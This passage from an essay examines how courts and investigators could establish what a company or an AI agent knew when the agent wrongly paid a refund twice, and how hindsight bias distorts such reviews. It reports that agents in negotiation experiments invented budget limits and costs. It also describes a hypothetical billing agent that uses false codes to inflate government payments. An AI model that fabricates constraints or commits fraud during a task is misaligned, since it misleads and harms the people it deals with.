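For fact A, the note about the earlier refund was on the clerk's screen. Under *Sulyma*, that would be good evidence of actual knowledge, because the clerk had only a few documents to read, but it would not be enough to establish it. If the clerk had written that the shop had already refunded the item, the evidence of knowledge would be overwhelming. If the clerk noticed that the note might concern the same item and paid without checking, that would be closer to recklessness. A clerk who misread the note or never noticed it would be at most negligent.

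For fact B, the clerk never saw the fraud warning, so they had no actual knowledge of it unless they learned of it some other way. Constructive knowledge is also doubtful, because nothing on the page indicated that lines were missing.

The 40-line cut would be evidence of wilful blindness only in someone who chose or kept it to avoid seeing such warnings. An engineer who chose it to save money, without suspecting that it hid anything, was not wilfully blind. If the engineer later ignored customers' complaints showing that warnings were going missing, recklessness would become plausible.

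For fact C, the clerk had the old limit in front of them and did not query the database that held the new one. This is a fairly typical dispute about constructive knowledge. The clerk could easily have found the new limit, so a court would ask whether they had a reason to check, such as a standing rule about large payments or a general practice among the shop's clerks.

Failing to check would rarely count as wilful blindness. *Global-Tech* requires deliberate actions to avoid learning a fact, and a clerk who forgot to query the database took none. The outcome is less certain for a clerk who suspected that the limit had dropped and chose not to look. *SuperValu* describes deliberate ignorance as intentionally avoiding steps to confirm the truth, which seems to cover a conscious decision not to query the database.

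### Where the clerk is a poor comparison

The clerk can remember things that are not in the documents on the screen. If the shop had announced the new limit at a staff meeting in February, the clerk might well have remembered it on 3 March, and a court could infer knowledge from the attendance list. If an agent had received the same announcement in a February session, that would not show that it knew the limit in March unless the scaffold had saved the announcement and put it back into the context. In the road-sign example, the driver knows what the sign means because of a conversation earlier in the day. An agent in the driver's place would need that conversation in its context when it chose its speed.

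A clerk can also receive a document without reading it, and much of the argument in *Sulyma* was about the difference between receiving and reading. A model processes all the text in its context on every call, so an operator who has the exact context has better proof of exposure than Intel's website records could provide. But that proof is much weaker evidence of awareness than it would be for a person. If records showed that a clerk had read the note aloud a minute before approving the refund, few courts would believe that the clerk had not taken it in.

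Constructive knowledge depends on what a reasonable person would have done, and the equivalent standard for an agent isn't obvious. An agent can query a database in a second, so it seems fair to expect more checks from it than from a busy clerk. It may also have far more general knowledge than a clerk. But it may miss a cue that any clerk would notice, such as a colleague's remark that the policy folder is out of date.

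The evidence also comes from different sources. A clerk can testify under oath about what they remember, while an agent's later explanation comes from a new model call. Courts often infer a person's state of mind from motives such as a bonus or fear of dismissal. An agent has no salary to protect, so an investigator would look instead at its instructions and at what its training rewarded.

An investigator can rerun the agent's decision many times with and without the note, which is impossible with a clerk. But the results show how the agent tends to decide, while the legal standards for knowledge concern what it knew on one occasion, 3 March.

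## Whose knowledge counts when a machine made the decision

Suppose the shop sues the customer to recover its 900 euros. In many legal systems, people who pay money knowing they do not owe it cannot reclaim it. The customer was honestly confused about which items the shop had refunded, and argues that the shop knew it did not owe the money because the note about the earlier refund was in its agent's context. If a clerk had understood the note and approved the payment anyway, a court might well treat the clerk's knowledge as the shop's. Lawyers use the term attribution for treating one actor's conduct or knowledge as another's. But no person at the shop saw the note on 3 March, so the court would first have to decide whose knowledge counts.

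### A trading program and its programmer

The best-known judgment on this question is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors, had written almost alone. The software based its prices on other traders' orders, so Boonen had programmed a fallback price to use when there were no orders. He set it at 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04.

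On 19 April 2017, Quoine's failure to update several critical systems left the exchange with very few orders. Its software calculated that two customers trading with borrowed money might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was Boonen's. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

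Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the two customers had been mistaken about the price. Under Singapore law, this defence works only if the other side knew of the mistake, or should have known of it and acted unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. Commentators had pointed out that if the law required knowledge at the moment of contracting, this defence could never succeed against companies that traded by algorithm.

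Four of the five judges looked to the programmer instead. They asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the software, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. He did not have to foresee this particular failure, only the type of mistake. The judges also counted what he learned after writing the software, up to when the contract was formed. If the period had ended with the programming, a company could discover that its program was exploiting a mistake, leave it running, and rely on the programmer's ignorance a year earlier.

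The majority found that Boonen had no such knowledge. He had foreseen that the exchange might run out of orders, but he chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. B2C2 was therefore entitled to the bitcoin. The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. This second finding almost decided the case by itself, so the majority's discussion of knowledge was partly an alternative ground.

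At 6:15 on the morning after the trades, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave the email little weight because it showed only what Boonen thought afterwards, and because a man who had planned to exploit such a failure was unlikely to report it. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, considered it the key document. He would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. He thought such a trader would obviously have seen an error, since B2C2 recognised it as soon as it saw the trades. He would have allowed Quoine to undo the contracts, because nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

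Mance objected that almost no claim could meet the majority's test, because Boonen would have had to predict the breakdown or believe that every possible trade at his price would be a mistake. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. The majority replied that imagining a human trader at the moment of the deal was artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without one and had not bargained for a right to review the results. This argument is reasonable for professional traders who want certainty, but less persuasive for a shop's customer, who may not know that software approves the refunds.

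### Why *Quoine* does not settle cases about AI agents

The majority relied on B2C2's software being deterministic. It said that the software always gave the same output for the same input and that it could not develop its own responses to changing conditions. Both descriptions fitted B2C2's program, but an agent built on a language model can fit the first without the second. If the refund agent ran at temperature zero on deterministic software, it would always give the same output for the same input, but nobody would have chosen in advance how it responds to a note about an earlier refund.

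The second description is probably the one that matters. It made sense to ask what Boonen knew because he had picked the price of 10 bitcoin himself. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own".

The refund agent also has no clear programmer. The provider trained the model, the vendor wrote the scaffold, and the shop wrote the instructions, but none of them decided to pay refunds twice. A court that asked only what they knew about this kind of payment would usually find that they knew nothing relevant.

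The majority's approach does suit the parts of an agent that are ordinary code, such as the 40-line cut. An investigator can ask why an engineer chose that limit, and whether anyone at the vendor or the shop learned before 10:14 on 3 March that it was hiding warnings. A complaint from 2 March would count, but one from 4 March would count only if it showed what someone had known earlier.

### How the law decides what an organisation knows

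Courts have long had to decide what companies know, even though companies, like machines, have no minds. In US law, a principal (the person or company that an agent acts for) generally has notice of any fact that its agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact matters to the agent's duties. The rule has an exception for agents who act against the principal's interests, such as an employee who steals from the till.

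The refund agent probably isn't an agent in the legal sense, though this rule would settle the matter if it were. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the refund agent that had the note was the shop's instrument, so there was no legal agent whose knowledge could pass to the shop.

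A broader rule might apply instead, under which a company has notice of the contents of its own records. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) cites a 1952 New Jersey decision for this rule in a footnote. The shop would then have notice of the earlier refund, the new limit in its policy database, and probably the fraud warning. But large companies store far more than anyone could read, and having notice of a fact is often legally weaker than actually knowing it, as Intel found in *Sulyma*.

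Some courts add together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The bank had to report cash transactions of that size and did not. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew other parts, the bank knew them all. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies could otherwise avoid liability by dividing knowledge among their employees. The jury still had to find that the bank had broken the law wilfully.

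This reasoning would favour the customer in the fraud warning example. One component of the shop's system received the warning and another approved the payment, much as a teller might know about a withdrawal and a manager about the reporting rule. But the bank's case concerned what people knew, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to text that no person had read.

Courts have also limited the doctrine. In 2009, the federal appeals court in Washington said in a case against Philip Morris that a company's guilty intent depends on the intent of specific employees. The next year, the same court refused to let the government prove knowledge under the False Claims Act by adding up what a contractor's employees knew. It would therefore be harder to prove that the shop committed fraud than to prove only that it had certain information.

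German courts focus on how a company handles its information. In a 1996 case about the sale of contaminated land, the Federal Court of Justice held that organisations must store information that is likely to matter later, pass it on to those who need it, and consult it when there is a reason to. If an organisation fails to do this, a court can treat it as knowing what it should have learned from its files. The aim is to leave people who deal with a company no worse off than if they had dealt with one person who remembered everything relevant.

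This doctrine fits agents unusually well because it covers both of the shop's technical failures. The scaffold did not pass on line 52, and the search index did not reflect a rule that staff had entered five days earlier. The doctrine's limits also suit the refund case, since a company only has to store information that seems likely to matter, and only has to look for it when it has a reason. But in 2016 the same court refused to combine the knowledge of several employees to establish intentional wrongdoing, so the doctrine is much more useful for showing that the shop should have known about the new limit than for proving that it cheated anyone.

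The Australian law professor Elise Bant argues that the systems a company adopts and keeps, including its policies and procedures, embody what it knows and intends. Under this theory, which she calls "systems intentionality", nobody has to find a guilty individual. In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), the High Court of Australia held that a college had acted unconscionably. The college had removed two checks from its enrolment process, knowing this increased the risk of enrolling unsuitable students who would then owe the government money. Some judges drew on Bant's theory in their separate reasons. The case concerned unconscionable conduct under consumer law, so it supports her approach but doesn't make it a general test for knowledge.

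One wrong payment reveals little about the shop's systems. An investigator would learn far more from a record that the agent had been refunding 3% of items twice for six months, and that the managers had decided a check would cost more than the losses. To establish this, the investigator would need statistics and minutes of meetings as well as the log of one decision.

### Holding the people behind the agent to an objective standard

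Some legal scholars think looking for a guilty mind at all is a mistake. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) starts from the view that AI programs do not have intentions the way humans do. If a law applies only to people who act knowingly, a company might escape it by having a program act instead.

One proposal holds that nobody should owe less care because they replaced a person with an AI agent. It would change the law in two ways. First, courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Second, where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human actor, it should require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program. Where the law sets a higher standard for humans, such as the strict duties of a financial trustee, the same standard should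 apply when a program does the work.

Their justification is that a program has no freedom to lose and cannot be frightened into silence. The law often asks what a speaker really believed, partly because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes may stay silent. The weakness in this argument is that people would pay the damages, so an AI company deciding whether to let its model discuss politicians could be deterred in much the same way as a newspaper.

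Ayres and Balkin's approach would make much of the forensic work on fact A unnecessary for deciding liability. A court would ask whether the shop should have added ordinary code to block second refunds, and whether the vendor should have tested what its 40-line cut removed. It would not have to know whether the agent had overlooked the note or disregarded it. If a clerk would normally have seen the whole account history, the shop could hardly defend itself by saying its agent saw only part of it. A precaution matters only if it would have prevented the loss, and the log would still help show whether it would have.

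### Inferring fault from the system itself

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, also want to hold people responsible, but they would keep the different levels of fault. They treat three observable features of an AI system as evidence about the people who made or used it:

- What the system pursues is evidence of intent. A model rewarded for evading copyright protection suggests that its developer meant to infringe, while an instruction to maximise engagement at all costs suggests recklessness or negligence.
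- What the system can predict is evidence of what its makers could foresee.
- The system's safety design is evidence of how much care they took.

They compare the second feature to a drug company's clinical data. If the data predicted a side effect, the company cannot call it unforeseeable. Likewise, a developer should not be able to claim ignorance of a risk its own system had logged. The shop's fraud warning is close to this kind of evidence, because software had produced it before the payment. Under this approach, the warning's failure to reach the model would not excuse whoever designed its path.

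Mukherjee and Chang go further by including "embedded knowledge", the information a model absorbed in training. A large model's training data covers almost every known kind of harm, so counting this knowledge could make nearly any harm foreseeable. They leave the limits to the courts. A developer's own test results or a logged risk score seem much better evidence than the presence of a topic in the training data.

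Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law has always used intent as a practical tool and has never simply reported on what happens in someone's head. In a contract dispute, for example, a court asks what a person's words reasonably conveyed, even if the person was secretly joking. They would therefore let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and hold the people behind it responsible. They list five factors:

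- how much the system acts on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is

A system could meet the threshold for a civil claim and fall short of the one for a crime.

The paper supports the argument with two experiments. In 50 trials, agents faced a series of failures and never drifted from their goal, even when they stopped trying to carry it out. In 100 negotiations, pairs of agents always reached agreement, and they regularly invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions. The coding agent Claude Code designed and ran these experiments and did the first evaluation with little human direction. The results are reasonable evidence that such behaviour is foreseeable, which matters when judging whether someone who deployed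 an agent was reckless. They are less useful for deciding what an agent knew, because none of the five factors concerns whether a particular fact had reached it.

The factor about explanation could have a large practical effect, because Gervais and Nay suggest that courts may assume the worst when defendants control a system and cannot explain its behaviour. The shop could explain how the fraud warning disappeared and why the search returned the old limit. But neither the shop nor anyone else could fully explain why the model approved the payment despite the note. If courts applied the suggestion strictly, even the most careful operator would lose on that point. It would be fairer to apply it only to operators who failed to keep records they could have kept.

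### Asking what the agent itself knew

O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents. They are mainly concerned with future agents that can do anything a human expert can do on a computer. They argue that if such an agent can reason about the law and change its behaviour accordingly, the law can require it to obey, whether or not it counts as a person with rights. Similarly, they say, if a knife could recognise that someone was about to commit murder with it and retract its own blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. The people who develop and use an AI agent would have to ensure that it obeys the law.

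Many legal duties involve a mental state, so the paper considers how a court could find one in an AI agent. One possible rule is that an agent knows any information that someone put into it while it was running. The rule might also cover information from later training, or information repeated often in the original training data. A court could instead rely on the agent's written reasoning, on measurements inside the model, or on all the evidence together. The paper does not commit to any of these methods.

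The input rule would be simple to apply. The refund agent would count as knowing about the earlier refund, because the note was in its context, but not about the fraud warning or the new limit. The rule would also be harsher than the law for people, where receiving a document is not enough to show knowledge of its contents. Agents can fail to use much of their context, so the rule would often attribute knowledge that had no effect on their behaviour. But it would give operators a strong incentive to make agents use the information they receive.

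The last option is to drop the mental state requirement. A court would ask whether the agent did the prohibited act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. This is close to Ayres and Balkin's approach, except that it judges the agent's conduct rather than the care its makers took. The difference could decide the case for fact B, because a reasonable person who had seen only 40 lines might have approved the refund, while a reasonable vendor might have noticed that the scaffold was cutting off warnings.

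Making AI agents legal persons would not by itself solve the problem of proof. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, she writes, nonhuman legal persons such as companies, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced under the law. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. Being able to question someone is particularly important when investigating what an agent knew, because the agent's own later explanation is weak evidence.

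### The gap in criminal law

Criminal law is the hardest case for theories that trace everything back to people. In a Mondaq article, the lawyers Peterson and Nolette (2025) imagine a struggling hospital that tells an agent to handle its billing, maximise its income and obey the law. After several months, the agent starts using false codes that inflate what the government pays. Health care fraud requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully", and no person did. The staff may have been careless, but carelessness is not enough for that crime.

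In their second example, a trading firm unknowingly gives its agent a version of the US legal code from before 2010, when Congress explicitly banned "spoofing" (placing orders with the intention of cancelling them). The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it on a large scale. The refund agent also relied on outdated information, but spoofing can lead to prison. Prosecutors could not easily convict an individual for what the agent did, because punishing people for acts they neither directed nor knew about raises constitutional problems. To convict the company, they would usually have to prove that an employee had a guilty mind.

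Gervais and Nay think recklessness can fill part of this gap. The court would ask whether someone consciously ignored a serious risk when deciding to deploy the agent. But this works only for crimes where recklessness is enough. For fraud, a prosecutor would need more, such as evidence that the hospital's managers saw its income jump, suspected false billing and deliberately avoided checking. Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to turn to civil law in the meantime. In the hospital example, reckless disregard of the truth would be enough under the False Claims Act, which also allows triple damages. In the long term, they expect courts and juries to adapt their ideas of what it means to act "knowingly". They suggest legislatures could act sooner by lowering the required mental state for some crimes or holding responsible executives strictly liable, as US food and drug law already does for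 minor offences.

### What courts and legislatures have done so far

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court considered whether a developer knows that its model's output is false. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. The journalist discovered the error and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. Because the court considered him a public figure, he had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

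Walters argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT sometimes invented facts. The court held that knowing mistakes were possible fell far short of knowing that this statement was probably false, and ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Its other reasons were that the journalist had seen warnings about errors and had not believed the accusation, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, and that he had suffered no actual damage.

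The court looked at what OpenAI's people knew and did not treat anything in the model as OpenAI's belief. That is consistent with the majority in *Quoine*, although the Georgia court was applying a different rule. The court's approach also suggests that a general warning is weak evidence of knowledge about one event. A statement in the vendor's manual that long tool outputs might be incomplete would not prove that the shop knew about the missing fraud warning. A developer that had received a specific complaint about Walters and done nothing would have been in a much weaker position.

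Courts have found it easier to attribute an AI system's conduct than its knowledge. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about discounted fares. Air Canada suggested that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said, but the tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the passenger only had to show that the airline had not taken reasonable care. Similarly, Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute that lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing.

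California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The shop could not answer a customer's claim by saying that the agent had decided by itself, and the vendor could not use that defence against the shop. Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Claimants must still prove every element of their claim, including what the shop knew if the claim requires it, so the criminal cases that Peterson and Nolette describe would be no easier to win.

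### What each approach needs from the refund record

| Approach | What a court would examine | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| *Quoine* majority | What programmers and operators knew before the payment | Change history, complaints and messages up to 10:14 on 3 March |
| Mance's dissent | What a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have concluded | Both refunds and the complete account history |
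| German law | Whether the company stored, passed on and consulted information | Both versions of the tool output, index updates, database dates |
| Bant | The systems the company adopted and kept | Policies, error rates over time, decisions about safeguards |
| Ayres and Balkin | Whether the people behind the agent took reasonable care | Tests, known failures, the cost of a better design |
| Mukherjee and Chang | What the system's features suggest about those people | Instructions, logged warnings and risk scores, safety design |
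| Gervais and Nay | Five factors, with a threshold that depends on the claim | How much freedom the agent had, its behaviour over the session, an explanation of the failure |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | What the agent itself knew, or what someone with its information would have expected | The exact context, the reasoning trace, measurements inside the model |

The approaches disagree most about fact B, the fraud warning that was in the shop's system but not in the model's context. If a court asks what the agent knew, the warning's absence from the context is close to a complete defence. German law, or a rule that companies have notice of their own records, would count that absence against the shop. This is another reason to record tool output before and after the scaffold cuts it.

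They also differ on timing. The majority in *Quoine* considers knowledge only up to the formation of the contract, while Mance gives weight to how people react when they first see the result. Suppose an employee looked at the refund on the morning of 4 March and immediately wrote, "We've paid this twice." Under the majority's approach, that message would be weak evidence of what the shop knew on 3 March, but for Mance it would be good evidence that anyone who had looked at the payment would have recognised the mistake.

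The choice of approach could decide the shop's claim against its customer for the 900 euros. If the court applied the input rule and treated the agent's knowledge as the shop's, the shop would count as having known about the earlier refund when it paid, and it might lose. If the court asked what people at the shop knew, the shop would have paid by mistake and could probably recover the money.

An old English case, *Kelly v Solari* (1841), favours the shop. A life insurer paid out on a lapsed policy. Its directors had known about the lapse but said they had forgotten it. The court held that the insurer could recover the money if they really had forgotten, however careless they had been. Having once known a fact does not prevent recovery, so having a note of it in the context of a model call probably should not either, unless there is good evidence that someone at the shop knew the payment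 was not due.

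## Hindsight bias in reviewing an agent's decision

A court that asks what a reasonable clerk would have noticed on 3 March already knows that the shop paid twice, and so does the engineer who opens the log. Knowing this can make the double payment seem more foreseeable than it was (hindsight bias). It can also make the approval seem like a worse decision, even if the reviewer's estimate of the risk stays the same (outcome bias).

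### Overestimating what anyone could have foreseen

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each event had four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the event had ended. Four other groups each read a final sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had happened, so three of these groups read a false ending. Everyone then estimated from the description how likely each outcome had been.

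Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the average effect of knowing it was still 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess the answers of other students who did not know it, the effect was 8.7 points. This second task is close to that of an investigator, who has to work out how a situation looked to someone else.

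The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated each fact's relevance on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats scored 5.8 among students who read that the British won and 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas won. Similarly, a reviewer who knows about the double payment will probably give more weight to the note about the earlier refund.

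Later research supports the effect but suggests it is often modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are of equal size.

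Direct replications of Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success with 890 participants in 2021 and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. Results also depend on how researchers measure the bias. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them, but misremembered their own expectations as closer to what had happened. An investigator therefore can't assume that a particular reviewer is biased, and can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount.

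### Judging a decision by its result

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) isolated outcome bias by keeping the probabilities fixed. In one of their cases, a doctor decides to go ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life but kills 8% of patients. Twenty students rated the thinking behind this and similar decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The doctor's decision averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

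Seven of the last eight students in the experiment said that outcomes should not affect ratings of a decision, but their own ratings showed the bias. It also appeared in ratings of bets on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could suspect the gambler of overlooking something. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 people and again found an effect.

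Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome can be legitimate evidence of a bad decision if the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. If a bridge collapses and its engineer left no record of the calculations, the collapse is a reason to suspect that they were poor. This argument is much weaker when the reviewer has the agent's exact context, because the outcome then reveals little more about what the agent knew.

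Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgments. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 real cases in which patients had suffered harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that was identical except that a temporary injury became permanent, or the reverse. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. The experiment doesn't separate hindsight bias from outcome bias, since the reviewers may have thought the permanent injuries were easier to foresee, or may simply have judged them more harshly.

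### Legal rules against hindsight

US law often requires judges and juries to assess an act from the perspective of the time it took place, as *SuperValu* did for what a company believed. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), a diabetic man hurried out of a shop because the queue for orange juice was too long. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped him, and police injured him during the stop. The Supreme Court held that courts must judge the use of force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, "rather than with the 20/20 vision of hindsight".

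In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the court rejected a rule under which judges considered only the seconds when an officer was in danger, because earlier events can affect whether the officer's use of force was reasonable. A review of an agent's decision likewise needs to include the events that led to it, and should exclude only what nobody could have known by then.

The business judgment rule protects company directors. In Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, courts presume that directors made a business decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. A bad result alone does not overcome this presumption. Directors can also lose the rule's protection when the result is good, as in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors in that case approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, at a price well above the market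 price of the shares. The court found them grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves properly.

If the shop were a Delaware company, this rule could protect directors who had studied the refund agent's error rates before approving its use. It would not protect the agent's approval of the 900 euros. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence might help the vendor more. If the vendor removed the 40-line cut on 5 March, the shop could not use that repair to prove that the vendor was negligent. The shop could still use the repair for some other purposes, such as showing that a repair was possible if the vendor disputed this.

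Ordinary negligence law also judges people by what they knew or should have known before the harm. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can do this. Their 76 students listened to evidence about a city that could hire a bridge operator each winter to prevent a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million. Under a formula that the judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a precaution is required if:

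cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

The operator was therefore worth hiring only if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. In a version set before any flood, 24% of students decided the city should hire the operator. In a version set at a trial after a flood, 57% decided it should have. The students judged alone and heard nothing about the burden of proof, so a real jury might behave differently.

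Professional judges can show the bias too. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes a 2016 experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan with 84 German judges. The judges who knew the outcome of a criminal case considered the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. Earlier evidence on judges was sparse and inconsistent.

### How a complete log can make the problem worse

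A complete log protects against invented explanations, but it also gives a reviewer who knows the outcome more entries to mistake for warnings. Suppose a log has 2,000 entries, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking, by coincidence, like a warning of what went wrong. The chance of at least one such entry is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. A reviewer who searches for "refunded" or "fraud" will find it in seconds, without seeing the hundreds of others that suggested a different outcome or meant nothing.

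The historian Roberta Wohlstetter described the same problem with the intelligence available before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Fischhoff quotes her remark that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event. Even a summary such as "facts A, B and C" makes the signal look clear, because it lists three warnings together and leaves out everything else. It also mixes information the agent had with information it never received.

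The comparison with Pearl Harbor is imperfect because an intelligence officer may never get to a particular report, while a model processes its whole context. The best models are also very good at finding a single fact in a long text, so an agent has less excuse for overlooking a note. But the reviewer still has to ask how clearly the note indicated a problem before anyone knew there was one.

### Asking why the action made sense

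To resist hindsight, accident investigators use the principle that people usually do what seems reasonable given their goals, their knowledge and what they are paying attention to. Investigators should therefore find out why an action made sense at the time, instead of listing what the person should have done. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker popularised this principle in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*. David Woods and colleagues, in a passage quoted in a commentary on Fischhoff's paper, warn that reviewers who know the outcome tend to simplify the situation and miss its uncertainties and trade-offs.

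For the refund agent, the investigator should read the context in order and ask what supported an approval. The customer wanted the money, the retrieved policy allowed 900 euros, and the 40 visible lines contained no fraud warning. Only the note counted against approval. The investigator should also look for instructions that could have pressured the agent, such as a demand to settle complaints in one message.

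The principle assumes that there was a reason for the action. A person's action usually has one, but an agent's output is sampled at random, so the action under review may be one the agent would choose in only 2% of samples. An investigator determined to make sense of it may invent a rationale. Sampling the decision again, where possible, is a useful check.

Critics also object that the principle can excuse poor design. If the approval was reasonable given 40 lines of history, the inquiry might end there, even though somebody chose to hide the other 21. Dekker would also ask why that cut made sense to the engineer who made it. This is a good way to find causes, but it can continue indefinitely, since every choice made some sense to someone. At some point the investigator or court has to compare the choice with a standard, such as whether a careful engineer would have tested what the cut removed.

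### A review procedure

The following procedure needs one person who knows the outcome and prepares the files, and at least two reviewers who don't know it.

1. **Freeze the context.** The preparer copies the exact context of the model call at 10:14:07 on 3 March, and leaves out the agent's response and everything recorded later. To review the 40-line cut instead, the preparer freezes the information that the engineer had when choosing it.
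2. **Hide the outcome.** The files have neutral names, and nobody calls the case an incident.
3. **Mix in similar runs.** The preparer adds perhaps 19 other refund requests of similar size, most of which ended well. A reviewer who receives a single file will guess that something went wrong, because companies rarely investigate refunds that cause no trouble.
4. **Record judgments in stages.** For each file, reviewers write down the probability that the shop does not owe the refund, the lines that influenced them, and whether they would approve, refuse or check. They then see the agent's action, followed by the lines that the scaffold cut, the new limit and finally the outcome. They add a new judgment at each stage without changing the earlier ones.
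5. **Count harmless warnings.** Someone searches earlier sessions for the same warning sign and finds out how often the refund was in fact owed.

The changes in the reviewers' estimate between stages show how much each missing piece of information affected them. If the estimate rises from 10% to 80% when they see line 52, the warning affected them strongly. If it rises only when they learn the outcome, hindsight is a likely explanation.

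Before publishing the report, an editor can also check it for language typical of hindsight bias. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether language models can find text that biases readers, lists phrases such as "it was always clear that" and "they should have known", as well as the habit of citing early warnings while ignoring the uncertainty at the time. Such phrases are a reason to recheck a claim but don't prove it is biased, since sometimes people really should have known.

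### How often the warning was harmless

Suppose the shop's staff have checked 10,000 earlier requests for refunds of about 900 euros. These numbers are invented.

| | Refund owed | Refund not owed | Share not owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context had a note about an earlier refund | 380 | 20 | 5% |
| No such note | 9,590 | 10 | 0.1% |

An investigator who looked only at the 30 requests that the shop should have refused would find a note in 20 of them, or 67%, and might conclude that the note was an obvious warning. But the agent had to judge the risk from the note. The shop owed the refund in 380 of the 400 requests with a note, perhaps because the note usually concerned another item in the same order.

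This doesn't excuse the approval. Suppose it costs the shop 5 euros for an employee to check a request. By Hand's formula, a check is worthwhile when the expected loss is greater than that:

with a note: 0.05 × €900 = €45

without a note: 0.001 × €900 = about €0.90

The shop should therefore check requests with a note and approve the rest, even though 95% of the checks will find nothing wrong. A reviewer affected by hindsight might agree about the note, but might also demand checks on all 10,000 requests, which would cost 50,000 euros. Checking the 9,600 without a note would cost 48,000 euros and prevent about 9,000 euros of losses.

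The result depends on which earlier requests count as similar. If the note on 3 March gave the same item number as the new request, the investigator should count only notes with matching numbers. The share not owed might then be 80% instead of 5%. Someone who knows the outcome may choose the group that makes the agent look best or worst. The investigator should therefore define the group before anyone counts the results, and use only data from before 3 March.

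### Which steps reduce the bias

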